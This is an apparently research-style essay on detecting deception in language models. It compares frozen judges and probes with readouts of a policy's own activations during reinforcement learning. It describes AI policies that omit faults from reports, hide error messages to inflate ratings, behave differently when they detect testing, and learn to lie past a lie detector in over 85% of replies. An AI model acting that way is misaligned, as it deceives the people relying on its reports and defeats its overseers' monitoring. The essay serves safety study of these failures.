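# Frozen External Readers and Readouts of a Model's Own Activations: What Each Can Observe and How Training Affects It

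## The two places from which a model can be read

A language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. Developers train it by letting it write, scoring the text, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. The scores can come from a separate model that reads the finished text and whose own settings never change, or from a measuring instrument attached to the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. These two methods fail in different ways, and researchers working on honesty in AI systems increasingly study what each can detect and how training affects that.

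In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, the system being trained is called the policy. Suppose a water company uses a policy to read the overnight logs of a pumping station with three pumps and write a status report for the manager. The log for pump 3 shows a bearing at 96 °C, above its limit of 80 °C. The policy writes: "Pumps 1 and 2 ran normally and the station met its output target." Both statements are true, but the report omits the fault in pump 3.

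### From text to activations and back

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. A transformer, the standard design, may have 12 to 96 blocks or more, according to an earlier draft of the same textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). In each block, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a small network processes the result, and the block adds its output to the vector it received. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations.

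After the last block, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For the input "So long and thanks for", the textbook's illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

In the pumping station example, the policy turns the line about the hot bearing into vectors, and attention can carry some information about it forward to the position where the policy is writing "normally". That information may be present in the activations without affecting which word the policy outputs. At every step the network computes many thousands of numbers and the program keeps one token, so much of what the network has computed does not appear in the text.

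A network's weights are its trained settings. A large model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while it answers a question. The network computes new activations for each text, but the same weights and tokens produce the same activations, apart from rounding differences.

### Probes, and how to score them

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and estimates whether a concept, such as deception, is present. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a tool for studying what a network's individual layers do.

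To build one for the pumping station, someone would collect a few hundred reports together with the logs behind them, and label each according to whether it leaves out a fault. The model processes them all, and the researcher records the activations at one layer, often near the middle. A fitting procedure then adjusts the probe's weights until reports with an omission get high scores and the others get low ones. In the simplest form that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the score is

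s = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b )

where xⱼ is the activation vector at token j, n is the number of tokens, w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant. The product w·xⱼ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing w and b to make the cross-entropy small, a penalty that grows as the probe puts less probability on the correct label.

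Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the prompts users send to Gemini. These probes add very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. They also tested a second language model prompted to classify the same text, which takes far more computation but which they regard as more robust to unfamiliar input. Probes fitted to short prompts did poorly on long ones. A probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples, which can be narrower than the concept its builder intended.

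A detector flags a case when its score is above a chosen threshold, and two rates measure its accuracy at that threshold. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. Suppose a probe gives four reports that hide a fault scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives four honest reports scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags three deceptive reports and one honest one, so its true positive rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the last deceptive report but also flags a second honest one.

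AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the deceptive report scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. A detector with a good AUROC can still fail at a fixed threshold. If training later halved all eight scores, the AUROC would still be 0.81, but a threshold of 0.5 would catch no deceptive reports.

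### What a reward does to the policy

To train the policy, a developer has it write several reports from the same logs and gives each one a numerical reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses a policy gradient method in which the policy produces eight answers to each prompt, and training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. This method needs a reward for each sampled text but no access to the workings of whatever produced the reward, so either a judge's verdict or a probe's score can be used.

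The update changes weights that the policy uses to process every text. Training the policy to write shorter reports may therefore also change how it encodes an overheating bearing, even though no reward depended on that encoding. Researchers call this representation drift.

Developers often add a brake. The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler) charges the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is a static model, most often the instruction-tuned one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average of

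r − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Token by token, the charge is roughly β times the gap between the two models' log-probabilities. If the policy gives "normally" a probability of 0.6 where the reference gives 0.3, the gap is ln 2, about 0.69, and with β at 0.1 the policy loses 0.07 of reward. The aim is to keep the policy from wandering off into text that exploits errors in the reward, though *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training leaves the penalty out. It also applies only to output probabilities. Two networks can arrive at the same probabilities by way of different activations, so the penalty holds the activations in place only indirectly.

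### One report, three readings

A frozen reader is a separate model with fixed weights that reads the policy's text. The most familiar kind is a judge model that answers in words. It receives the tokens of an instruction such as "rate this report for accuracy and completeness", the report, and anything else the developer attaches, but no values from inside the policy. It computes its own activations from these tokens and writes a verdict. Given the report alone, the judge has little to object to, although if the instruction mentions that the station has three pumps, it might deduct some marks because the report omits pump 3. With the logs attached, the judge can find the 96 °C reading and mark the report down.

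The other kind of frozen reader is a probe on a frozen copy of the policy, and it is easy to mistake for an internal measurement of the policy. Before training starts, the developer saves a copy and fits the probe to the copy's activations. After the policy writes its report, the developer feeds the text through the copy, and the probe scores the activations the copy computes. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Features as Rewards* at the company Goodfire to train a model to make fewer false claims.

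If the copy receives only the report, its activations can reflect only what the report conveys. If it also receives the logs, its activations can reflect the hot bearing, and at the very start of training they match the policy's own because the weights and tokens are identical. The activations then diverge as training changes the policy's weights. Suppose that after a thousand updates the policy has learned to leave out faults because clean reports received higher reward. The copy never went through those updates, so its activations can reflect what the policy now encodes about its own omission only to the extent that the wording reveals it.

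A policy readout is computed from the activations of the policy itself. In the example, the probe takes the vectors that the policy computes as it writes "normally", without passing the report through another model. If those vectors encode that pump 3 has a fault, or that the report is omitting one, a probe for the right concept can detect this even if the wording doesn't reveal it. The policy "knows" about the fault only in the sense that its activations encode it. Latent knowledge is the usual term for what a model represents internally, whether or not it appears in the model's text.

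A probe can fail if the policy no longer encodes the overheating bearing by the time it writes the sentence. A probe that does respond to overheating is still a poor detector of deception, because it will respond just as strongly to a report that mentions the fault as to one that hides it.

### Four arrangements

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a single formula in which the reader may be the current policy, a frozen copy of it or a separate model. With a policy readout, the developer must also decide how to use the score. They can keep it out of training and use it only for audit, add it to the reward as a plain number, or let the gradient flow through it. In the last case, the training procedure calculates how each of the policy's weights affects the score and adjusts the weights to change it.

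| Arrangement | What it reads | Which weights move | Can training change the reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reader | The policy's text, plus any other text the developer supplies | The policy's; the reader's stay fixed | Only by changing the text |
| Policy readout, audit only | The policy's activations | The policy's, in response to other rewards | Yes, through representation drift, though no reward favours it |
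| Policy readout, score in the reward | The policy's activations | The policy's, towards outputs that earn a good score | Yes, through drift and because training favours outputs whose activations score well |
| Policy readout, gradient flows too | The policy's activations | The policy's, towards outputs that earn a good score and towards activations that do | Yes, directly, even for a text that stays the same |

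Suppose the company penalises the policy whenever the probe responds. If the probe's score enters the reward as a plain number, the policy writes its eight reports and training favours those that did not trigger the probe. Some of them may mention the bearing. Others may still omit it, but with activations that happened to fall on the harmless side of the threshold. If training differentiates through the probe, it does not depend on such a report appearing by chance. It can adjust the weights until the probe no longer responds to the original report, with the wording unchanged. The forum post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes differentiating through a probe as giving strong signals on how to break it. Leaving the gradient out is milder, but Fel and colleagues warn that it does not freeze the reader, since the policy's activations still change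 with each update.

In the table, the probe's weights are treated as fixed. A developer can also refit the probe at intervals during training, an option the forum post lists, and then both the probe and the policy change.

### What is frozen in a "frozen probe"

Papers use the phrase "frozen probe" for a probe whose weights stay fixed, even if the model it reads changes. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to the trained models. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a probe fitted to 1,600 true and false statements and then scored on each altered model's own activations, with tables of how far the readings drifted. Both are policy readouts because the model had changed after the probe was fitted.

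*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a frozen reader. A model under training writes practice tasks, a frozen reference model processes each task, and a probe on the reference model's activations supplies the reward. The reader counts as frozen because training changes neither the reference model nor the probe.

Training the policy can make a probe with fixed weights miss a fault that the policy still encodes. Suppose the probe reads two numbers with weights (1, 0), and the alarm goes off at a score of 2. Before training, the policy encodes the bearing fault as (3, 1), so the score is 3 and the alarm goes off. After training, the policy encodes the same fault as (1, 3), so the score is 1 and the alarm stays silent.

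Whether a probe is a frozen reader or a policy readout depends on whose activations its score comes from, and whether training can change the weights that produce them. The same probe can therefore be both at different times. Prasad and colleagues used their reward probes as frozen readers when they ran them on the original model during training, and as policy readouts when they later ran them on the trained policy. The distinction between judges and probes doesn't help much here, because a reward model, the usual source of scores in training on human preferences, is more or less a probe on its own last layer, as a comment under the forum post points out.

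A frozen reader takes only text as input, but training the policy cannot alter it. A readout of the policy's own activations can detect knowledge and intentions that never appear in the text, but training the policy can also change what the readout shows.

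## What cannot be learned about a model from its outputs alone

A frozen reader's score depends only on the policy's text and on whatever else the developer gives the reader. Suppose that two internal states, z₁ and z₂, lead the policy to write every possible text with the same probability. The chance that a reader returns the score s is

P(s | z, c) = Σ_y P(s | y, c) · P(y | z, c)

where y runs over the possible texts and c is the other material the reader has. The state z appears only in the last factor, which is the same for z₁ and z₂. Every reader therefore gives the two states the same scores equally often. The argument makes no assumption about the reader's ability, so it applies to a judge model, a probe on a frozen copy and a human expert alike.

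### How much a score can carry

Most pairs of states don't match perfectly, and the data-processing inequality covers the cases in between. It uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which is the number of bits by which learning B reduces the uncertainty about A on average. Let Z be the policy's hidden state just before it starts to write, Y the text it then writes, and S the reader's score. The inequality is

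I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;Y)

so a score never carries more information about the hidden state than the text does. The proof in *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) relies on the chain rule, which splits what two things jointly reveal into what the first reveals and what the second adds. Applied to Y and S in both orders, it gives

I(Z;Y) + I(Z;S | Y) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y | S)

The term I(Z;S | Y) is the information the score adds about Z once the text is known. It is zero because the reader computes the score from only the text and possibly some randomness of its own. The last term can't be negative, so dropping it gives the inequality.

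In this form the result holds only for a reader that has nothing but the text. Suppose the policy writes the same reassuring sentence every night. Y never varies, so I(Z;Y) is zero. A judge that also has the pumping station's logs will still give lower scores on nights with a fault, and those scores correlate with Z because the policy's hidden state encodes the same logs. The general statement is

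I(Z;S | C) ≤ I(Z;Y | C)

where C is everything the reader receives besides the policy's text, such as instructions, logs and retrieved documents. Context that only the policy has stays out of C.

A network's hidden state is a function of its input tokens and its weights, so a reader with all of the policy's tokens and its current weights could recompute Z. If Z is still uncertain once C is fixed, the reader must be missing some of the context or the weights. The activations themselves lose almost nothing of the context. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states in a standard transformer, and found no two identical states in billions of tests on six models.

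*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of that proof to the model's output probabilities. If the extension is right, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same output distribution in one network, so the perfect match described at the start of this section is rare. This helps little in practice because a reader usually gets one sampled text rather than the distribution. If one state leads to the word "normally" with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51, a reader needs about 27,000 samples to tell the states apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

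The inequality also assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which contain the enemy's plans but are useless until someone decrypts them. For a reader with limited computing power, processing can create usable information, so a better judge may extract much more from the same report, although the total cannot exceed I(Z;Y | C).

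### Did the policy know?

A policy might write the false sentence "Pump 3 ran normally" in 100 reports. In 20 of them, its input included the pump's 96 °C reading and its activations encoded the fault. In the other 80, a broken data link had cut the log short, so the policy guessed. The reader has to judge whether the policy's activations encoded the fault, but it sees only the sentence, which is identical in all 100 reports.

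Let q be the probability that the reader answers "it knew". Since the text is always the same, q is the same for both groups, and the reader's expected accuracy is

0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q

Accuracy is highest at q = 0, so no reader can exceed 80%, and the reader that reaches 80% always answers "mistake" and detects no positive cases. A reader's true and false positive rates are equal at every q, so its AUROC is 0.5.

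A small difference in wording would help the reader somewhat. Suppose the policy adds "according to the available data" to half of the 80 mistaken reports and to none of the others. The reader can then identify those 40 as mistakes. Only 20 of the remaining 60 are knowing falsehoods, so "mistake" is still the better guess for each, and accuracy stays at 80%. But the AUROC rises to 0.75, and a company with time to investigate 60 reports would find all 20 knowing falsehoods.

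### Three kinds of hidden fact

Some facts encoded in the policy are also available to the external reader. A reader that has a bearing's maximum operating temperature can flag a false statement about it without access to the policy's hidden state. For such facts, the lack of access hardly matters if the developer only wants to know whether the report is true, and not whether the policy had encoded the correct answer.

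*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that predict from a question alone whether a model will answer it correctly, comparing probes on that model's own activations with probes on the activations of other models of similar size. On the full test sets, the outside probes did about as well for two of three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. The models agreed about 80% of the time on which factual questions they got right, so one model's success was a good predictor of another's. On the questions where they disagreed, probes on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on facts and none on mathematics. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama3-70B did. Both papers study honest errors, so their findings may not apply to knowledge that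 a policy conceals. Activations can also outperform simple statistics of the text, but *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that they don't outperform every reader of the text.

Other facts reach the policy through later training or through context that the reader lacks. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of 65,000 examples around facts in a system prompt (the instructions and background a model receives before the conversation). In one example, the prompt contains an internal log showing that an app recommended age-inappropriate content to minors. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply is that nothing has. The reply alone doesn't reveal the deception, but a reader that also has the system prompt can spot the contradiction.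 The developer can therefore often fix this problem by giving the reader more context.

A policy's intentions are harder to learn, since there may be no document about them to give the reader. If the policy leaves out the bearing fault because clean reports earned higher reward, the logs show the omission but not the reason for it. A policy that left the fault out to save space could produce the same report. The reader can infer a motive only from behaviour, and it usually needs more than one text to do so.

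### Asking more than once

With several texts, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes I(Z; Y₁, …, Yₙ | C), which can be much larger than the information in any one text. In the example of the 100 false reports, suppose the developer also asks the policy for the night's highest bearing temperature. In the 20 cases where the policy had the reading, it answers "96 °C" 30% of the time and otherwise claims to have no data. In the other 80, it always says it has no data. Asking once exposes 6 of the 20 knowing falsehoods on average and raises accuracy to 86%. Asking five times independently exposes about 83% of them and raises accuracy to nearly 97%. If the policy always claimed to have no data, repeating the question would provide no further information.

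Cundy and Gleave mention an earlier lie detector that asks a model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the answers.

A developer can also change the circumstances and compare how the model behaves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes two versions of a model, one that believes the grader rewards completing the task while the company's leadership demands honesty, and one that believes the reverse. Late in reinforcement learning, the model broke an explicit promise in only 9% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the opposite. An earlier checkpoint showed only a small gap. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a log. The difference between conditions is good evidence that the model was responding to its grader, which no single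 broken promise would show.

Behavioural testing fails if the model behaves differently only in conditions that nobody tests. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes the equivalence argument for whole models. After any finite test, a set of hypotheses about the model's aims still predict the same results, and no rule based on those results can choose among them. More tests can shrink this set, but perhaps not enough if the model detects cues that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implied. Because the model was built to do this, the experiment shows that such a policy can exist, but not how often training produces one. Behavioural tests can still find concrete failures and put bounds on behaviour within the conditions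 they cover.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

When a reader's judgements are used as rewards, what the reader cannot observe also affects what the policy learns. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and training favours the kind they prefer. In the paper's model, the policy sees the full state of its environment, while the evaluator gets only an observation. The evaluator uses that observation to assign a probability to each sequence of states that could have occurred, and tends to prefer the option with the higher expected return under those probabilities.

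Write G for the true return of a sequence and G_obs for the return the evaluator expects after seeing the observation. J and J_obs are the averages of these over everything the policy does. Ordinary training maximises J_obs, though what matters is J. Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's mistakes with two quantities:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)  and  E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

E⁺ is overestimation and E⁻ is underestimation. Two kinds of failure are defined by comparison with the truly best policy. In **deceptive inflation**, average overestimation and J_obs are both higher than under the best policy. In **overjustification**, average underestimation and J are both lower, because the policy gives up too much performance to correct the evaluator's doubts. It is like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done.

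Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, if training settles on a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't maximise J_obs, at least one of the failures must be present. By definition, J_obs equals J plus average overestimation minus average underestimation. The trained policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the best policy, so it must have higher average overestimation or lower average underestimation than the best policy.

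Consider an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. In one setting, the installation succeeds half the time, a failure loses 5 points and hiding it loses 1 more. When the evaluator sees no message, it thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried the installation. Leaving errors visible has a true value of 3.5 and hiding them 3.0, but the evaluator estimates the value of hiding them at 4.5, so training selects hiding. Training would favor leaving errors visible only if the evaluator, on seeing no message, put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6.

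The smallest example Lang and colleagues found in which both failures occur, and a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs resolves them, has five states: a start S, an end T, and A, B and C in between. The policy makes three moves and can stay in T once it gets there. The evaluator can recognise S, B and C but cannot tell A from T. A policy that goes straight to T and stays there therefore leaves the same record as one that visits A first. Lang and colleagues leave the values general, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the evaluator sees that record and believes there is an 80% probability that the policy visited A.

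Suppose state A is harmful and earns −10, each step in T earns 1, and the other states earn 0. Going straight to T is best and earns 3. But the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.8 to a visit to A, which would have brought the total to −8, so it estimates the total as 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−8) = −5.8. A pointless detour through B earns only 2, but the evaluator can observe that it was harmless, so training selects the detour, which is an example of overjustification.

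Now suppose A gives +10, each step in T gives −1, and an attempt to reach A fails half the time and ends in B. The best policy tries for A and then moves on to C, where the evaluator can tell what happened. Its average return is 4. Going straight to T returns −3, but the evaluator thinks this policy probably visited A and estimates its return as 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 8 = 5.8. Training therefore selects the policy that never tries for A, which is deceptive inflation.

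In both cases the evaluator is wrong about how often the policy visits A. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs would equal J for an evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly. A frozen reader is unlikely to meet this condition, because its expectations stay fixed while the policy changes. Even with perfect calibration, it could determine only that 20 of the 100 false reports were made knowingly and could not identify which ones.

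An algorithm that knows the evaluator's beliefs can correct for them, at least in part. In the five-state example, it can recover the true returns up to a constant. In the software example it can't, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the feedback determines only a weighted average of the two rewards. Correcting for beliefs led to the best policy in three of four simulated cases where ordinary training failed.

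### Modelling the evaluator, or showing it more

Some later work tries to make that correction practical. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of a few features that people care about, since nobody forms probabilities over complete histories of an environment. It shows that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations cover the combinations of features that can occur. This result is theoretical, and the paper's proposal to build such belief models from large AI models is preliminary. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) supports the premise with a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly changed their preferences.

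An omission is weak evidence of bad intent. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes take an action that hides information, because its choice of action can tell the person something more important.

The more direct remedy is to show the evaluator more. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a monitor that sees the agent's full record of actions and results and is rewarded for exposing deception. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's accusations, and the agent receives a penalty for those the verifier confirms. If the verifier is perfect and the penalty is larger than the gain from deceiving, honest behaviour is the only stable outcome. In tests with models of 4 to 8 billion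 parameters, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26% at reducing deception in a role-playing task. I expect it to help most with missing context, since the monitor still has no access to the agent's activations.

### When a frozen copy shares the policy's knowledge

Until training changes the policy's weights, a probe on a frozen copy of the policy gives the same reading as a probe on the policy itself, even for an intention, provided the copy receives every token the policy received, including tool results and any private reasoning. This doesn't violate the inequality, because once the context and weights are fixed, there is no uncertainty about Z.

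Withholding context immediately ends the match between the copy and the policy, while later training ends it more gradually and not equally for all three kinds of fact. The copy keeps what both models knew at the start, so it can still check reports against that knowledge however much the policy changes, but it misses what the policy learns afterwards. Suppose training teaches the policy that the station's error code E7 means a failing bearing, and the policy writes "Pump 3 logged E7, a routine notice." The copy has the log and the report, but it can't tell that the report is wrong because it never learned what E7 means. Adding the maintenance manual to its input would fix that.

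If the policy acquires an intention during training, the copy can only infer it from what the policy writes, because no manual would describe it. The developer could temporarily restore the match between copy and policy by making a fresh copy. But training has shaped the new copy's weights too, so the reader would no longer be isolated from training.

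## Training on a frozen reader's scores

Training can change a frozen reader's score only by changing the text, so a false report can't earn a better reward if its wording stays the same. Training also can't make the reader misjudge more texts than it did at the start, but every real reader already gives high scores to some false texts, and the policy can learn to write those.

In one experiment, training on a frozen reader's scores made a model more accurate. In another, under some conditions, it produced a model that lied in more than 85% of its replies, and the detector missed nearly all of those lies.

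### Rewarding a model for correcting its own errors

Prasad and colleagues used their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), to reduce false claims in long factual answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. A stronger model with web search can check such claims, but it is too expensive to use for reinforcement learning. They estimate that the searches alone would have cost about $344,000 over the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 for computing the rewards with probes.

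The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than Gemma. Gemma answered about 21,000 questions on biography, law, medicine and other subjects, four times each. Gemini extracted the checkable claims and looked each one up twice, and a verdict counted only if both runs agreed. Of the roughly 5 million labeled claims, 65% were supported, 23% were not and the rest were unclear. Gemma then responded to each of the 1.1 million unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the responses that tried to correct or retract the claim.

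The team used these labels to fit four probes to the original Gemma's activations. The localization probe marks the tokens that make up a claim, such as one answer's claim that the baseball player Babe Ruth won 12 World Series titles. The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. If the estimate reaches 0.7, the program opens a side conversation in which the policy must maintain, retract or correct the claim. In the Babe Ruth example, the trained policy corrected the number to seven. The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error without adding a new one. The retraction probe does the same for responses that only withdraw the claim, and checks that they withdraw the right part of it.

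During training, all four probes ran as frozen readers on the original Gemma's activations. The correction and retraction probes supplied most of the reward. The original Gemma also gave written judgments of the responses, though not of their factual accuracy. An illegible response earned −0.2, and a response earned nothing if it was vague, mentioned the fact-checking set-up or maintained the claim. A correction could earn up to 0.95, but only 0.65 if it was less specific than the claim it replaced. A retraction could earn at most about 0.62, because the team wanted the policy to correct what it could and retract the rest. These rules block several ways of raising a probe's score with empty wording.

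### What the 58% consists of

On 999 test questions, the finished system left 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma. That result is for the trained policy with its monitor still running. For each flagged claim, the policy wrote 32 candidate responses, and the probes helped pick one.

About 10 points of the reduction come from the policy itself, which wrote fewer false claims even without the monitor. Another 35 come from placing corrections in the running text. The policy continues from the corrected passage, so later sentences don't build on the error, and it may also write more carefully after a correction. The remaining 13 points come from errors that the responses resolved directly.

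Much of this reduction doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The original Gemma already achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitor and its own corrections placed in the text. Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on the data behind the two reward probes and tested the result with a single random seed.

| System, with corrections placed in the text | Overall reduction | From the model itself | From corrections in context | From direct fixes |
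|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLFR, best of 32 responses | 58% | 10 | 35 | 13 |
| Gemma fine-tuned on the probes' data | 39% | about −1 | 33 | 8 |
| Original Gemma with the monitor | about 31% | 0 | 25 | about 6 |

The 10 points are the clearest evidence about training. The original Gemma made 63.6 claims per answer, of which about 17.5 were false. The trained policy made 63.4 claims per answer, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims. When Gemini compared whole answers in pairs, it chose the trained policy's 50.9% of the time. Training rewarded only the responses to flagged claims, so the improvement in the policy's first drafts was a side effect.

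At test time the monitor read the trained policy's own activations. Its precision was .85, so 85% of the claims it flagged were false. Its recall, or true positive rate, was .56, so it missed 44% of the false claims. These rates roughly reproduce the 13 points. For every 100 false claims by the original model, 55 remain after the other two effects. The monitor flags about 31 of them, and the policy properly fixes or retracts 58% of those, or about 18. But the monitor also flags five or six true claims, and the trained policy almost never keeps a flagged claim. Subtracting those five or six leaves a net gain of 12 or 13.

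Training damaged true claims because the reward rules give no credit for maintaining a claim. In one sampled answer about contract law, the policy used an apparently hypothetical example of a sculptor who refuses to finish a statue, then broke off to write that no such sculptor was known. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken response near the start disrupted the rest of the answer. After one such mistake, the policy kept discussing a real Supreme Court case while repeatedly writing that it had no knowledge of the case. A frozen probe can't prevent this kind of failure, since the reward favoured it.

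### One model as probe and as judge

Prasad and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring responses with the same frozen model, using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The original Gemma wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim. A majority vote among them determined whether to correct, retract or maintain the claim, and the highest-scoring response of the winning type was then selected. Selecting by Gemma's ratings resolved about 22% of the correctly flagged errors, and selecting by the probes' scores resolved nearly 15 percentage points more.

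The probes and the judge used the same weights, so the probes' lead can't come from privileged access to the policy. The paper concludes that Gemma's activations encode a good ranking of the responses that Gemma can't express when asked. That is plausible, but the probes had also learned from more than 600,000 graded responses, while the judge had only its instructions. A judge fine-tuned on the same grades would have been a fairer comparison and might have closed some of the gap.

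In an earlier version of the project, the team trained a policy on the judge's ratings, and the policy made more false claims than before. They blame the judge, which was poor at telling good responses from bad ones. The run was too expensive to repeat with the final method, so it is weak evidence about judges in general, but it illustrates that training on a reader's scores can make a policy worse even when the reader is safe from tampering.

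### Could the probes still read the trained policy?

After training, Prasad and colleagues compared reward probes run on the policy's own activations with the same probes run on the original Gemma's activations. Each version chose the best of 32 responses to every flagged claim, and the share of errors fixed or retracted was almost the same. The company can therefore run one model at test time instead of two.

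The monitor's recall also stayed about the same after training. In the test without corrections in the text, it was .61 on the trained policy, and the detailed results for the original Gemma imply a recall of about .62.

These findings are encouraging but narrow. The reward-probe comparison used one random seed and tested only whether the probes still ranked responses usefully, not whether their scores stayed the same. Training also had not changed the policy much. On factual claims, the average KL divergence between the two models' token probabilities was below 0.02 per token.

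In Goodfire's account of the work, Prasad and colleagues go further and conclude that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't support that comparison because the probes read a frozen copy during training, so the policy gained nothing by changing its own activations, and only representation drift would be expected to change them. A run rewarded on the policy's own activations would have tested the claim, but none of the comparison runs did this. In the same account, they call the transfer result "only a first data point", which seems about right. They write in the paper that further optimization might make evasion the easier option.

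### Paying for lies that a detector misses

Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector study starts from a less favourable situation, in which people prefer a deceptive answer if they don't notice the deception. A company might have many inexpensive raters who are easily misled and a few expensive ones who check the facts. It could fit a lie detector to a small sample labelled by the expensive raters, then send those raters only the answers that the detector flags. Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of rater with a fixed rule and tested whether the resulting models became honest.

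Each of their 65,000 examples pairs a truthful reply with one that contradicts the prompt. They used 5% of the pairs to build the detector, a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that reads the activations at the end of the reply. They kept another 5% for the final tests. In the remaining 58,500 pairs, an undetected lie scored 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1.

These values determined which reply the simulated rater chose:

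P(lie chosen over truth) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

An undetected lie therefore beat the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie did so 12% of the time. (The paper's text gives 5% for detected lies, but its formula gives 12%. So does *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary by FAR.AI, the AI safety nonprofit where Cundy and Gleave did the work.)

The detector has no further role in training. A reward model, another language model that outputs a single number, learns from the raters' choices and then scores the policy's replies. The policy never receives the detector's scores, so it can learn to evade the detector only if the reward model has learned from examples which kinds of lie the detector tends to miss.

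The detector is a frozen reader because it labelled replies using the original Llama's activations. Cundy and Gleave also used the original model's activations in their main tests of the trained policies.

Although the scheme pays for undetected lies, it doesn't pay for lying indiscriminately. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a policy that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

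2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Lying earns more than the 1 point for honesty only when t is below one third. If the detector catches more than half of ordinary lies, a policy can earn more by lying only if it has learned to tell lies that the detector catches less than a third of the time.

### Honest and deceptive outcomes

Cundy and Gleave trained policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). GRPO is an on-policy method, meaning that the policy learns from its own replies. It uses policy gradients, and here it sampled eight replies to each prompt. DPO was off-policy here, because the policy learned from the fixed pairs of replies and the raters' choices, and generated no replies during training.

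When the detector's true positive rate was below about 70%, GRPO usually produced policies that lied in more than 85% of their replies. The lying rate fell steeply with more sensitive detectors. The paper examines three of the trained policies in detail, on 100 prompts each.

| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
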